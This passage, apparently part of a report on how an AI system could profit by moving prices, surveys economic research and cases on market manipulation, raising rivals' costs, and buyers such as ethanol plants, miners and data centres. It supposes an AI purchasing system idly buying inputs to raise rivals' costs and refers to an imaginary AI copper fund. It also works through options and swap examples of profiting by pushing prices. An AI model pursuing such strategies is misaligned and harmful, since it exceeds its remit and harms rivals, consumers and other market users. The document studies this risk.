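A classic corner is impossible with a cash-settled contract, because the trader cannot demand goods that the seller does not have. Kumar and Seppi (1992), in *Futures Manipulation with "Cash Settlement"*, showed that manipulation can still be profitable. A trader first takes a position in futures, then trades in the spot market, where people buy and sell the good itself, to move the price that determines the payout. Onur and Reiffen explain that, in this model, other traders cannot tell the manipulator's spot orders from those of someone with real information, so they revise their view of what the good is worth. The profits fall towards zero as more manipulators enter.

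The contract market is often much larger than the market that sets its price. *Competition and Manipulation in Derivative Contract Markets* (Zhang, 2021) gives the example of natural gas in Houston, where weekly trades of about 1.4 million units set a benchmark price. For many delivery months, contracts on more than 75 million units paid out according to that benchmark. D in the profit formula can therefore be very large compared with the purchases needed to move the price.

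Zhang's model also includes the responses of other traders, which the profit formula leaves out. If n traders compete in the spot market, each extra contract leads its holder to bid for 1/(n − 1) more units at any given price. That is half a unit with three traders and a tenth with 11. More competition makes the price harder to move, so a trader has less reason to try to move it.

In this model, manipulation does harm because the payout no longer matches the risk people wanted to insure against. For example, an airline that buys contracts to protect against expensive fuel may receive too little because someone has pushed the benchmark down. The traders gain on average from moving the price in their own favour, but they also lose from one another's manipulation. In some cases they all end up worse off, and limiting the size of their contract positions would help everyone.

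Onur and Reiffen tested similar reasoning on human traders in Chicago's corn futures market. Until June 2012, the exchange based its daily settlement price only on trades made on its physical floor in the final minute. About 12 per cent of the day's floor trading took place in that minute, compared with 4.5 per cent of electronic trading. Floor traders were more likely to be buying the more contracts they already held. After the exchange began to count electronic trades as well, floor trading in the final minute fell sharply. The pattern fits the theory, but it does not prove that any particular trader manipulated the price.

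A return to physical delivery would not remove the problem. *Manipulation of Cash-Settled Futures Contracts* (Pirrong, 2001) showed that for any cash-settled contract, a delivery contract can be designed that is harder for a large buyer to corner. But that contract would be easier for large sellers to manipulate.

### Raising rivals' costs

A company can have a linked position without owning a financial contract, because its own business may gain when its competitors' costs go up. Salop and Scheffman (1983) show in *Raising Rivals' Costs* that a company gains from raising those costs if, at its current output, the price it can charge rises by more than its own average cost does. Rivals with higher costs immediately produce less, which lets the company raise its price or sell more. The company doesn't have to drive them out of business, or sell at a loss for years first as it would in a price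 war.

One way to profit from moving a price is to buy up something rivals need. Salop and Scheffman (1986), in *Cost-Raising Strategies*, call this overbuying and show that it can pay even if the company has no use for what it buys. In an example that fits their model, a company sells a product for $8 that costs it $2 to make. Its smaller rivals need one unit of an input for each unit they produce, and they use all six million units available, at $2 each. The company buys two million of those units and leaves them idle, which raises the input's price to $4. The rivals now make two million fewer products, and the company sells two million more at the same $8. It earns an extra $12 million from those sales and pays $8 million for the idle input, so it gains $4 million.

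An unrelated industry that used the same input would also have to pay more for it, although the company would gain nothing from that industry's difficulties. Some of the loss is waste rather than a transfer to the input's sellers, because the idle units produce nothing.

The strategy works better when customers have few alternatives and the company depends less on the input than its rivals do. For example, a company that makes half of its own supply pays the higher market price only on the other half. Salop and Scheffman did not model rivals' countermeasures, which would limit the profit in some cases.

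An AI system that manages purchasing for a manufacturer could find this strategy without trading in financial markets. It would need to control enough of the input's supply, and its score would have to include the manufacturer's sales as well as purchasing costs.

### Profit from volatility

So far the system has needed the price to move in a particular direction, but with options it can profit from movement either way. A call option gives its holder the right to buy at a fixed price, and a put option gives the right to sell at a fixed price. The holder can let the option lapse if using it would lose money.

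Suppose a good costs $10 and is equally likely to end the month $1 higher or $1 lower. A call option to buy it at $10 pays $1 if the price rises and nothing if it falls, an average of 50 cents. If the swing doubles to $2, the average payout doubles to $1, although the expected price of the good is still $10. The holder of a futures contract gains nothing on average from the larger swing, because the losses grow as much as the gains.

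A system that holds a call and a put, each on 20 million units, can push the price in whichever direction is easier. If it buys 20 million units and the price rises to $12, the call pays $40 million, and the system loses $20 million on the units if it can resell them at $10. If it instead borrows and sells 20 million units and the price falls to $8, the put pays $40 million, and the system loses $20 million when it buys the units back at $10.

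The options also cost money. If the system paid $1 a unit for each pair, or $20 million in total, either plan would only break even. It does better if outside events have already moved the price. Suppose news has raised the price to $11. The system buys 20 million units, which raises the price to $13, and later resells them at $11. The options pay $60 million. After subtracting the $20 million loss on the goods and the $20 million paid for the options, the system has made $20 million. Hall's imaginary trader Flo profited in much the same way, by amplifying outside shocks.

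The system might be able to profit before the options expire. Buyers pay more for options when they expect larger price swings, so a holder can profit by making a market more erratic and then selling the options. Onur and Reiffen cite theoretical work showing that traders with large enough holdings of cash-settled options may try to move the price of the underlying asset. They also cite evidence that firms holding options on shares succeeded in moving those shares' closing prices on the day the options expired.

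Many traders who own options dampen price swings, because they protect their gains by selling some of the underlying asset after its price rises and buying some after it falls. Traders who have sold options and want to limit their losses do the reverse, and can amplify a price movement without intending to.

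## How much have buyers with a single aim raised costs for unrelated industries?

Most large buyers have no options or linked positions to profit from, but their purchases can still raise costs for people in unrelated industries. Ethanol producers, Bitcoin miners and the companies building AI data centres have all raised others' costs this way in the past twenty years. Because people and firms made these purchases, the cases are evidence of how concentrated buying affects others, but not of what an AI system would choose.

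The cost to other industries is hard to measure because prices also move for reasons unrelated to the buyer. It depends on the difference between the actual price and the price without the buyer. Nobody can observe the price without the buyer, so the accuracy of any cost estimate depends on the method used to estimate that price.

### Corn for fuel and the price of food

A 2005 US law made fuel companies blend a minimum amount of renewable fuel into petrol each year, and a 2007 law almost doubled that amount. Most of the fuel was ethanol made from corn. By 2009 the requirement was about 11 billion gallons, which took some 4.2 billion bushels of corn, or a third of the American crop. That corn contained about five per cent of the calories in the world's corn, wheat, rice and soybeans.

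Corn rose from about $2 a bushel to almost $8 between 2006 and 2008, but ethanol was only one possible cause. Drought had cut Australian harvests, and people in China were eating more meat, which takes a lot of grain to produce. In *Identifying Supply and Demand Elasticities of Agricultural Commodities*, Roberts and Schlenker (2010) used weather to separate these influences.

A bad harvest reduces supply without changing how much people want to eat, so the resulting price rise shows how readily buyers cut back. The shortfall also runs down stocks, which raises the price farmers expect the following year. How much more they then grow shows how readily supply responds. Roberts and Schlenker used this method on harvests from 1961 to 2003, measuring how far each country's yields were above or below their long-run trend.

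Supply and demand both responded weakly to price. A later draft by Berry, Roberts and Schlenker (2012), *Identifying Agricultural Demand and Supply Elasticities*, estimated the elasticity of supply at 0.11 and the elasticity of demand at 0.05. With ethanol taking five per cent of the calories, the price-impact formula gives 5 ÷ (0.11 + 0.05), a price rise of about 31 per cent. But up to a third of the calories in the corn are recovered as animal feed, which reduces the rise to about 20 per cent. The final version of the paper, Roberts and Schlenker (2013), reports this lower figure with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 14 to 35 per cent.

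The weather step makes a large difference. When Roberts and Schlenker compared prices with quantities without it, they found both elasticities close to zero and predicted a price rise of almost 200 per cent.

Their 2010 draft estimated that food buyers lost $155 billion a year, before allowing for the returned feed. Nearly all of that was a transfer to farmers. Consumption fell by only 1.5 per cent, and the method used for the 100-million-unit market values that lost use at little more than $1 billion. But 1.5 per cent of these crops would feed about 100 million people on 2,000 calories a day, although people eat only part of the crops directly. The transfer also moved money from countries that import food, including most developing countries, to countries that export it.

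The crops that went into ethanol were worth only about $26 billion at 2007 prices. Each dollar's worth cost other buyers about six dollars, because they had to pay more for all the crops they still bought.

Traders can soften the price rise from one bad harvest by selling from their stocks, but not the rise caused by a permanent new buyer, as Carter, Rausser and Smith (2017) point out in *Commodity Storage and the Market Effects of Biofuel Policies*. They used inventories and futures prices to distinguish lasting changes in demand from temporary ones. The 2007 law added about 1.3 billion bushels a year to the demand for corn, after allowing for feed. They estimate that this raised corn's long-run price by 31 per cent, with a 90 per cent interval of 5 to 95 per cent.

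The effect also reached other crops, since farmers who plant more corn have less land for them. *Environmental outcomes of the US Renewable Fuel Standard* estimates that the law raised soybean prices by 19 per cent and wheat prices by 20 per cent, although the uncertainty interval for soybeans includes zero. Its estimate for corn is also 31 per cent, but this is not a fully independent check because the paper starts from the same 1.3 billion bushels. Carter and colleagues also cite other researchers, who estimated that ethanol raised corn prices by less than 10 per cent in 2007.

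Part of the dispute is about how much the law itself increased biofuel production. The US Environmental Protection Agency concluded in January 2025 that the requirement had only a modest effect (Voegele, 2025, *EPA publishes third RFS impact report*). Oil was expensive for much of the period, so fuel companies might have bought a lot of ethanol anyway. For a livestock farmer buying corn, it makes no difference whether the law or the oil price brought ethanol plants into the market. *Land use effects of biofuel production in the US* avoids the question by comparing actual ethanol demand with demand held at its 2005 level. In its model, the growth in demand made corn 31.4 per cent more expensive in 2018.

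The biofuel blending requirement is still in force. Farm Policy News' *EPA Sets Record High Biofuel Blending Volumes* (2026) reports that the market for corn ethanol remains at 15 billion gallons in 2026 and 2027.

### Bitcoin miners and their neighbours

Cryptocurrency miners earn coins by running large banks of computers that process transactions. The computers need a great deal of electricity, so miners look for places where it is cheap, such as upstate New York. *When cryptomining comes to town* (Benetton, Compiani and Morse, 2023) studies how mining there affected other customers' electricity bills.

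Electricity prices vary with the weather, fuel costs and the local economy. To isolate the miners' effect, Benetton and colleagues used the price of Bitcoin, which traders around the world set. When Bitcoin rises, mining becomes more profitable and miners use more power, but a bakery in upstate New York has no reason to use more. If local electricity prices rise and fall with Bitcoin, the miners are the likely cause. They raise prices by pushing local demand to a level that only more expensive sources of power can meet.

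Benetton and colleagues then estimated that the miners added $92 million a year to small businesses' bills and $204 million a year to households' bills. They also found that the extra business tax local governments collected offset only a small part of this increase.

China hosted most of the world's cryptocurrency mining until it banned the industry in 2021. Electricity prices there were fixed, so when demand grew, the authorities rationed power instead of raising its price. In 52 inland city areas, annual investment in buildings and equipment fell by 19 per cent and wages by 10 per cent after miners arrived, according to SSTI's summary of the research. Accounting Today's *Cryptomining leads to higher overall electric bills in surrounding area* reports that the same research linked the miners' arrival to an 8.2 per cent drop in local GDP.

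These effects are very large for one industry's electricity use. Miners may have chosen cities where other industries were already leaving and had freed up power, in which case part of the decline would have happened without the miners. Benetton and colleagues report that cities with and without miners had been on similar paths before the miners arrived, which makes this less likely but does not rule it out. If the results are right, other users lost access to power instead of paying more for it, so holding the price down did not protect them.

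### Memory chips for data centres

The construction of AI data centres is the closest real case to the imaginary company whose system buys too much copper, although people at technology companies make these decisions. They want computing capacity, which requires two kinds of memory chips that phones and personal computers also need. DRAM holds what a device is working on, and NAND flash stores files.

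Mediasat's *IDC* (2026) gives the forecast that the market research firm IDC published on 2 December. AI orders and multi-year contracts now take up about half of memory makers' available capacity. Average prices rose by 47 per cent for DRAM and 63 per cent for NAND in the second quarter of 2026, and IDC expects memory makers' revenue to grow four- to fivefold over the year. It predicts these effects on the products that use the chips (the 2025 phone price and PC shipments follow from its growth rates):

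| | 2025 | 2026 | 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phones shipped, million | 1,270 | 1,090 | 953 |
| Average phone price | $455 | $586 | $682 |
| PCs shipped, million | 296 | 255 | 227 |

IDC expects average PC prices in the last quarter of 2026 to be 34.8 per cent higher than a year earlier, and to rise by another 15.7 per cent in 2027.

The rise in the average phone price overstates how much the price of any particular phone has risen, because cheap models are disappearing. Bez Kabli's *IDC cuts 2027 forecast for sub-$200 phones by 105 million* (2026) reports that shipments of phones costing less than $200 are set to fall from 533 million in 2025 to about 180 million in 2027. That would cut their market share from 42 to 19 per cent. If such phones cost $150 on average, this change alone would raise the average price of all phones from $455 to about $576, accounting for roughly half the increase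 IDC predicts by 2027.

IDC assumes that major brands will raise their prices by 10 to 30 per cent. That could understate the change, because some manufacturers are selling phones with less memory than before. Some phones in the under-$200 group will also stay on sale at slightly higher prices.

The poorest buyers are likely to lose the most. IDC expects phone shipments in 2027 to fall by 20.1 per cent in the Middle East and Africa, but by only 3 per cent in the United States, where more buyers choose expensive phones and pay in instalments.

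Nobody has yet isolated the effect of AI demand as carefully as researchers did for ethanol. IDC blames the fall in phone shipments mainly on the memory shortage, but consumer demand is also weakening, and some of the long-term contracts may not be for AI. Forecasts also differ. Counterpoint, another research firm, expects shipments to fall by 6 per cent in 2027, about half of IDC's figure. IDC now predicts a smaller fall for 2026 than it did in August in *Smartphone Shipments Set for Record 16.7% Drop in 2026* (Popal, Jeronimo and Reith, 2026).

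High prices should encourage memory makers to expand, but new capacity will not arrive until 2028. IDC expects the first new supply to go to AI and servers, which earn higher margins, and expects no relief for phone makers before the second half of that year. Some large cloud companies have already secured supplies into 2030 and 2031, according to ChannelNews' *Smartphone Prices Could Jump 30% In 2027 As AI Fuels Memory Shortage* (2026).

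### Power plants on standby

Data centres also compete with other users for electricity. The best figures come from PJM Interconnection, which runs the largest grid in the United States, covering 13 states and the District of Columbia. PJM's customers pay for the electricity they use and also for capacity, which is a promise from power plants to be available when demand peaks. PJM buys enough capacity to cover the peak it forecasts, at a price set by auction, usually years ahead, so a planned data centre can raise everyone's costs before it opens.

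PJM's independent market monitor, Monitoring Analytics, estimated in its *Market Monitor Report* (2026) that data centres added $29.4 billion to the cost of the last four capacity auctions, or 46 per cent of total charges of about $63.6 billion. On these figures, data centres raised capacity charges by 86 per cent. The auction prices come from The Energy News Beat's *Who Pays for the Data Center's Power Plant?*, and the breakdown of the extra cost comes from Hammer's *Data Centers Added $29 Billion to Power Bills in 13 States*.

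| Year starting in June | Price per megawatt per day | Data-centre demand in the forecast, megawatts | Extra cost due to data centres, $ billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | $269.92 | 7,927 | 9.3 |
| 2026 | $329.17 | 11,993 | 7.3 |
| 2027 | $333.44 | 17,071 | 6.5 |
| 2028 | $325.00 | 21,470 | 6.3 |

In the year before these four, the price was only $28.92.

Data-centre demand almost tripled, but the extra cost fell, partly because regulators capped the price in the last three auctions. The estimated cost without data centres rose from about $14 billion in the first two auctions combined to about $20 billion in the last two, so other factors also raised costs. Hammer lists the retirement of more than nine gigawatts of power plants, new rules that give less credit to wind and solar power, and delays in connecting new plants to the grid.

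The cap kept the bill down but left PJM 6,831 megawatts short of what it needed for 2028. Phillips's *Maryland Ratepayers Are Paying for Data Centers Built Elsewhere* reports that without the cap, the price would have been $554.72 and the auction would have cost $29.7 billion instead of $16.4 billion.

Most of the extra cost comes from data centres that did not exist when PJM made its forecasts. Monitoring Analytics estimated the total extra cost at $23.1 billion for the first three auctions, according to Utility Dive (2026). Forecast growth beyond existing data centres accounted for $21.3 billion, according to a separate Utility Dive report. If companies never build some of these centres, other customers will still have paid to prepare for them.

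In the first seven months of 2026, a megawatt-hour in PJM's wholesale market cost $116.53 in total. Utility Dive (2026) attributes $10.48 of that, or nine per cent, to data centres' effect on capacity charges, which are only part of the price of power. The total had risen by about $37 in a year, so this effect accounts for at most 28 per cent of the increase. The estimate excludes any effect data centres had on the price of the electricity itself or on the cost of transmission lines.

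### Who pays for the data centres' power

The $29.4 billion works out to about $110 a year over the four years for each of the 67 million people PJM serves, but businesses pay part of it. NPR's *AI data centers* (2026) cites an estimate that electricity customers in Maryland pay between $168 and $216 more a year, mainly because of data centres. New Jersey's regulator said capacity prices were the main reason monthly bills rose by between $22.67 and $28.02 in June 2025, though it did not calculate how much of the rise was due to data centres.

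PJM argues that customers pay less than the auction totals suggest, because some utilities own power plants or have already fixed their prices by contract. Maryland's consumer advocate, cited by Phillips in *Maryland Wants PJM's December Auction Delayed Over Data Center Costs*, says PJM's board nevertheless accepts that data-centre demand is a root cause of the shortage and the higher costs. Monitoring Analytics, which produced an estimate, also has a position in the dispute, since it wants data centres to buy their capacity in a separate auction.

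The next auction is due to run from 9 to 15 December 2026, and Monitoring Analytics warns that data centres could add another $5 billion to $10 billion to costs. Consumer advocates have asked federal regulators to delay the auction until PJM takes data centres out of its forecast. PJM refuses, because buying less capacity would make the grid less reliable.

Utilities reply that large new customers can lower everyone else's bills, because much of a grid's cost is fixed. Pacific Gas and Electric in California calls this "rate-reducing load growth" (Broadband Breakfast, *A California Utility, Its Grid Operator and Google on AI Power Demand*, 2026). If a network costs $1 billion a year and delivers 10 million megawatt-hours, the cost is $100 per megawatt-hour. If a new customer uses another two million without needing new lines, the cost falls to about $83.

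This works only where the grid has spare capacity, which PJM lacks. Customers may also miss out on the saving. *Data centers could lower your electricity bill. Will utilities let them?* (Burgess, 2026) argues that some utilities are keeping rates high by combining old sales figures with new costs.

*DOE Presses PJM On Ratepayer Protections From Large Load Costs* (Howland, 2026) reports that several utilities in PJM's area, including Dominion Energy and Exelon, have signed a voluntary pledge to protect other customers from price rises caused by large users. The Data Center Coalition, an industry group, says its members help by using less power at peak times, which reduces the need for new plants and lines. But CNA's *US data centers slash electric bills with brief demand cuts* explains that doing so also reduces a company's share of grid costs, and households have little chance to do the same.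 A lawyer for Virginia's regulator testified that residential customers paid 48 per cent of the cost of one transmission project that serves a data centre.

### The dispute over index funds

Commodity index funds hold futures contracts on a fixed list of goods such as oil, wheat and copper, and replace each contract before delivery is due, so they do not use up goods as ethanol plants, miners and data centres do. Pension funds and other investors use them mainly to spread their risks. The funds' holdings grew from about $15 billion in 2003 to at least $200 billion in mid-2008, while food and oil prices soared. In 2008 Michael Masters, a hedge fund manager, told the US Senate that the funds were a main cause of the price rises.

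Tang and Xiong (2012), in *Index Investment and the Financialization of Commodities*, compared commodities in the two most popular indices with commodities in neither. After 2004, prices in both groups began to move more closely with the price of oil, and the change was greater for the indexed commodities. Commodity prices in China showed no similar change, which is evidence against Chinese demand as the cause. This suggests that index investors made the prices of unrelated commodities move together more, but it does not show that they raised those prices.

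*New Evidence on the Financialization of Commodity Markets* (Henderson, Pearson and Wang, 2015) came closer to a direct test by studying notes that banks sell to investors and that pay out according to the price of a commodity. A bank that sells such a note buys futures to protect itself, and the timing depends on the sale, not on news about the commodity. Futures prices rose when the banks bought and fell when they later sold. The typical movement was well under one per cent, and the study covered only a few days around each trade, so its findings cannot explain years of high prices.

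The agricultural economists Scott Irwin and Dwight Sanders reject the charge against index funds. A futures contract needs a seller as well as a buyer, and traders can create as many as they like, so buying contracts does not take grain off the market. In *Testing the Masters Hypothesis in Commodity Futures Markets* (2012), they compared changes in index investment across 19 markets and found very little evidence that larger purchases went with higher returns or more volatile prices, in the same quarter or the next. But commodity prices vary so much from quarter to quarter that this test could easily miss a small effect.

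Roberts and Schlenker note that recorded commodity stocks fell for most of the boom. If futures buyers had pushed prices above the level at which people wanted to use the goods, the unused goods should have piled up.

If the elasticity of demand were only 0.05 and supply did not respond, storing about 0.5 per cent of a year's consumption would keep prices 10 per cent higher for that year. That amount could go unnoticed in poor statistics. Quadrupling the price, as happened to corn, would require storing about seven per cent, which would be hard to overlook. Index funds may therefore have moved prices a little, especially for short periods, but they probably did not cause the food price boom.

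### Why some buyers had large effects

| Buyers | Share of supply taken | Effect on price | Duration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ethanol plants | About 5% of world calories from four staple crops, before returned feed | Staple crops up about 20% | Since the mid-2000s |
| Bitcoin miners, upstate New York | Varied from town to town | Other customers' bills up $296 million a year | While mining was profitable |
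| AI data centres, memory | Up to half of available capacity | DRAM up 47% and NAND up 63% in one quarter | Until at least the second half of 2028 (forecast) |
| AI data centres, PJM capacity | Equal to about 14% of the capacity bought for 2028 | Charges up 86% over four auctions | June 2025 to May 2029, so far |
| Commodity index funds | None directly, since they bought futures | Under 1% for related trades; larger effects disputed | Days |

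Where the effects were large, the buyers left less for other users, who found it hard to cut back. Supply was also slow to grow because farmers need more land, memory makers need new factories, and PJM needs new power plants.

The buyers also kept buying as prices rose. Fuel companies had a legal quota to meet, and cloud companies that expect high returns from AI have signed multi-year contracts. Buyers with less money, such as people who would have bought a phone for under $200, did most of the cutting back.

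## Has anyone moved one market to profit in another?

Ethanol plants and data centres raised prices by buying goods they needed. Regulators and customers have accused traders of moving one price to profit from a second position that depended on it, which is closer to what the imaginary copper fund did. People and firms made the decisions in all four cases below, and a court found the accused liable only in the silver case.

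### Bank shares and index options in India

Jane Street, a New York trading firm, made about $3.8 billion in Indian markets between January 2023 and March 2025. In July 2025 the country's securities regulator, SEBI, accused it of earning part of that money by manipulation. The National Stock Exchange of India's *SEBI order in the matter of Index manipulation by Jane Street* (2025) sets out the case in detail for one day, 17 January 2024. (Dollar figures here use the October 2026 rate of about 96 rupees.)

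Bank Nifty is an index of 12 bank shares. Options on it expired that afternoon, and their payout depended on where the index closed. The options traded represented 353 times the value of the shares traded. More than 1.6 million people and firms traded the options, and many of them used the index to judge what an option was worth.

Bank shares opened sharply lower that morning after disappointing results from HDFC Bank. Jane Street bought shares and futures in almost all the banks, and accounted for 15 to 25 per cent of trading in most of them. The index rose 1.3 per cent in eight minutes, which made call options more expensive and put options cheaper. Jane Street sold calls and bought puts, so it would gain if the index fell. Just before noon it began selling the shares and futures, and the index closed 2.4 per cent below its level at the end of those eight minutes.

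| | Bank shares and futures | Index options |
|---|---|---|
| 9:15 to 11:47 | Buys $454 million | Adds a bet on a fall equivalent to $3.3 billion of shares |
| 11:49 to 15:30 | Sells $558 million | Closes some options, holds others until they expire |
| Result for the day | Loses $6.4 million | Gains $76 million |

On a bet of $3.3 billion, a one per cent fall in the index is worth roughly $33 million, five times what the firm lost on the shares and futures.

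SEBI reported this pattern on 15 days, with total gains of $407 million on the options and losses of $21 million on the shares and futures. On three other days, it said, Jane Street traded heavily only towards the close. On 10 July 2024, for example, the firm sold about $290 million of shares and futures in the last hour while holding options equivalent to a bet of up to $4.6 billion on a fall. The exchange sent the firm a warning letter in February 2025, but SEBI found similar trades in another index on three days that May. SEBI put the total unlawful gains at $503 million.

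Jane Street denies manipulation. In a letter to staff reported by Business Standard, it called the trades "basic index arbitrage", which here means buying the shares in an index and selling the index itself when it is priced above them. According to *More than arb*, option prices at the opening on 17 January implied an index more than 500 points above the level of the shares. Anyone who bought the shares and sold the index through options could lock in the difference, and their buying would push the shares up. On this account, the morning's rise came from arbitrage closing the gap.

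Arbitrage explains only part of the position, though. A trader who only wanted to lock in the gap would have sold about as much through options as it bought in shares, but Jane Street sold seven times as much. The rest was a bet that the index would fall. Such a bet can be legal, and a source told *More than arb* that the firm was running several strategies at once.

SEBI's evidence has weaknesses too. It measured price impact by adding up the differences between the price of each Jane Street trade and the price of the trade before it. By this measure, the firm pushed ICICI Bank's shares up by 1,653 rupees that morning and everyone else pushed them down by 1,659, although a share cost only about 1,000 rupees. The totals show that Jane Street bought aggressively, but not what the price would have been without the firm's trades. SEBI also chose nearly all the days it examined from the 30 on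 which the firm earned most from these options, so it could have missed days when the same trades lost money. And it counted the whole options profit as unlawful, although a bet against bank shares would probably have made money on 17 January anyway.

*Traders hedge on Jane Street manipulation claims* found that market-makers sided with SEBI and bankers accepted Jane Street's explanation that its trades were arbitrage, but most professionals wanted more facts.

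The people on the other side of the options trades lost money. SEBI's research shows that 91 per cent of individual traders in futures and options lost money in the 2025 financial year, according to The Telegraph India's *SAT halts Jane Street hearing, seeks Sebi’s reply on withheld documents*. That figure covers all their trading, so it doesn't measure their losses to Jane Street. Businesses outside finance probably noticed nothing, since the alleged distortion of share prices lasted only hours.

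SEBI issued the July 2025 order as an interim one, before hearing Jane Street's full defence. SEBI lifted the trading ban later that month, after the firm deposited the money, but Deccan Chronicle's *Jane Street Denies Market Manipulation to India Securities Court* (2026) reports that the firm had not resumed trading in India by October 2026. Jane Street's lawyer told the appeal tribunal that the index shares had risen when the firm sold.

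The appeal is about access to documents. Two reviews in 2024, one by the exchange and one by SEBI's surveillance department, reportedly found no evidence of manipulation. Jane Street wants to know why SEBI then investigated again. One review covered only 16 of the 27 months in SEBI's order and the other only 17, according to Mint's *Jane Street seeks Sebi-NSE correspondence in market manipulation case*. On 21 October 2026 the tribunal reserved its decision on the documents. SEBI told the tribunal that the case was still at the investigative stage (Business Standard's *Jane Street appeal*).

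### Electricity in the western United States

The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC), which regulates American wholesale power markets, made a similar accusation against the British bank Barclays. FERC's *Order Assessing Civil Penalties* (2013) concluded that Barclays traders had manipulated prices at four trading points in and around California between November 2006 and December 2008.

Barclays held electricity swaps, cash-settled contracts in which one side pays a fixed price and the other pays a daily index. The index was the volume-weighted average price of all next-day electricity sold at a given trading point. Anyone who bought enough next-day electricity could therefore raise the index and the swap payments based on it.

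In a hypothetical example, a bank holds swaps on 10,000 megawatt-hours that pay it the index price minus $50 for each megawatt-hour. It also agrees to deliver 4,000 megawatt-hours of physical electricity at the index price. It has no power of its own, so it must buy the electricity in the next-day market, and its buying raises the index from $50 to $51. The swaps pay $10,000. If the bank paid an average of $51.50 for the electricity, it loses 50 cents on each megawatt-hour it delivers, or $2,000 in total, leaving a profit of $8,000.

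The bank avoids the difficulty of reselling that a copper speculator would face, because it has already sold the power under the delivery contract, at an index price that its own purchases have raised. If its swaps would gain from a lower index, it can instead contract to buy power at the index price and then sell power to push the index down.

FERC counted 655 "product days" on which the traders followed this plan. The next-day trades generally made no economic sense on their own, and the traders behaved differently in months when they had no large swap position to protect. They also wrote to each other about "trying to drive price". FERC ordered Barclays to pay a $435 million penalty and give up $34.9 million in profits, and it fined four traders a total of $18 million.

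FERC's staff estimated the harm to other market participants at $139 million, about four times Barclays' alleged gain. The estimated harm is larger because the index also set the price of contracts that did not involve Barclays. Akin Gump's *FERC Directs Barclays To Pay $435 Million in Civil Penalties* notes FERC's view that the scheme affected what utilities and households paid for power. On days when Barclays' swaps gained from a lower price, the scheme would have helped some of these buyers and hurt power producers.

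Barclays and the traders denied the charges. The bank said it had asked FERC's staff during the investigation whether it should stop any of its trading, and had received no answer. FERC replied that the lack of an answer did not amount to permission. Barclays did not pay, and in October 2013 FERC asked a federal court to enforce the penalties (FERC, 2013). They settled in November 2017 for $105 million, with Barclays neither admitting nor denying a violation. No court decided whether the trades were manipulation.

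### The Hunt brothers' silver

Nelson Bunker Hunt and William Herbert Hunt, heirs to a Texas oil fortune, had been buying silver since the early 1970s. In 1979 they and a group of Saudi partners began buying much more, using futures contracts. Most speculators sell these contracts before they expire, but the group took delivery of large amounts of metal and stored it. As the price rose, they borrowed more against the silver they already held and used the loans to buy more. By early 1980 the group controlled well over 100 million ounces, while American industry used about 160 million a year.

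Silver cost about $6 an ounce at the start of 1979 and close to $50 in January 1980. The Hunts said they were protecting themselves against inflation, and many other investors were doing the same. Gold nearly quadrupled over those months. If silver had risen by the same proportion, it would have reached about $23. Fear of inflation could therefore plausibly explain a large part of the rise, though not easily all of it.

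The linked position in this case was in silver itself, since the bars and the futures gained value together. The cost fell on people who needed the metal. Photographic film is made with silver compounds, and it took some 65 million ounces a year, about two-fifths of the silver that American industry used. A price rise of $10 an ounce that lasted all year would have cost film makers $650 million. Hospitals also used film, for X-rays. In March 1980 the jeweller Tiffany condemned the hoarding of silver in a newspaper advertisement and complained of its effect on the price of everything from baby spoons to film.

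High prices also led households to sell coins and tea sets for melting, which added to the supply, so the Hunts had to keep buying to hold the price up. Then the exchanges changed their rules. In January 1980 New York's Commodity Exchange (COMEX) limited how much silver one trader could hold in futures, and two weeks later it allowed only trades that reduced existing positions. With new buyers shut out, the price fell from about $44 to $34 in a day. The Hunts complained that some members of the exchange's board stood to gain from the fall.

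On 27 March silver dropped from nearly $16 to below $11, and the brothers could not pay what they owed their brokers. Banks lent them $1.1 billion with the Federal Reserve's consent, because officials feared a broker might collapse. The brothers' plan to profit from silver had nearly damaged firms that had only lent money or handled the orders.

In 1988 a New York jury found that the Hunts had conspired to corner the silver market. It awarded damages that came to more than $130 million to Minpeco, a Peruvian state company that had lost money on the other side of the market in silver futures. The jewellers and makers of photographic film received nothing from the verdict. Both brothers went bankrupt and later accepted fines and a ban from American commodity trading.

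### The queue for aluminium

A manufacturer that buys aluminium pays the London Metal Exchange (LME) price plus a regional premium for metal that is available promptly. The LME licenses private warehouses, where owners can collect their stored metal. In 2010 the bank Goldman Sachs bought Metro, which ran most of the licensed aluminium storage in Detroit.

Metro paid owners to bring metal into its warehouses. LME rules required it to release at least 1,500 tonnes a day, and later 3,000, and it released little more than the minimum. At 3,000 tonnes a working day, orders for 1.2 million tonnes take 400 working days to clear, or more than a year and a half. A US Senate subcommittee reported in 2014 that Metro had also paid some owners to move metal from one of its warehouses to another, which used up places in the queue without supplying any manufacturer. The wait grew from about six weeks in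 2010 to more than 600 days in 2014.

Owners paid rent while they waited, at about 50 cents a tonne per day, or about $180 million a year for a million tonnes. Goldman's traders also built up a large holding of aluminium, so the bank could also have profited if the queue raised the value of metal outside the queue.

The American premium rose from about 6 cents a pound to more than 20. The brewer MillerCoors, which buys aluminium for cans, told the Senate in 2013 that the warehouse system had cost aluminium buyers $3 billion in the previous year. That figure makes sense only as a worldwide total, because if American buyers alone had borne it, the cost per pound would have exceeded the entire premium. Spread over the nearly 50 million tonnes used worldwide, it comes to about $60 a tonne, or less than a tenth of a cent per can.

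Goldman replied that the metal's owners, not the warehouses, had decided to store it. Interest rates were low and aluminium for later delivery cost more than aluminium for immediate delivery, so investors could buy metal, sell it forward and earn a safe profit by storing it until then. Most manufacturers bought directly from producers, and Goldman offered to supply any that had metal stuck in the queue. It also pointed out that the LME price had fallen while the premium rose.

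The rise in the premium may overstate what manufacturers lost. Someone who bought on the LME might receive only a place in the queue, so LME metal was worth less than metal available at once. Part of the rise may therefore have reflected a lower exchange price, without increasing the total manufacturers paid. They may still have lost some money.

From 2015, the LME required warehouses with long queues to release more metal than they took in. Goldman had sold Metro shortly before. The premium fell by more than half that year, but Chinese exports were also rising, so the fall does not prove that the queue caused the earlier rise.

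Manufacturers and other buyers sued Goldman, JPMorgan, the commodity trader Glencore and several warehouse companies for conspiring to raise the premium. In 2016 an appeals court rejected the claims of consumers and of businesses further down the supply chain because they did not take part in the market where the alleged conspiracy operated. It revived claims by direct buyers in 2019, but in 2021 a New York judge ruled against most of these buyers because they had bought their metal from producers that were not among the accused. The firms denied conspiring. These rulings were about who was entitled to sue, and an outsider harmed only through a price can lose on that question before a court considers the conduct itself.

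### A small market tied to a larger position

| Case | What the accused could move | What gained from it | First official action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jane Street (alleged) | Bank shares, for hours | Index options equivalent to seven times the shares | A warning, 17 months after the first day cited |
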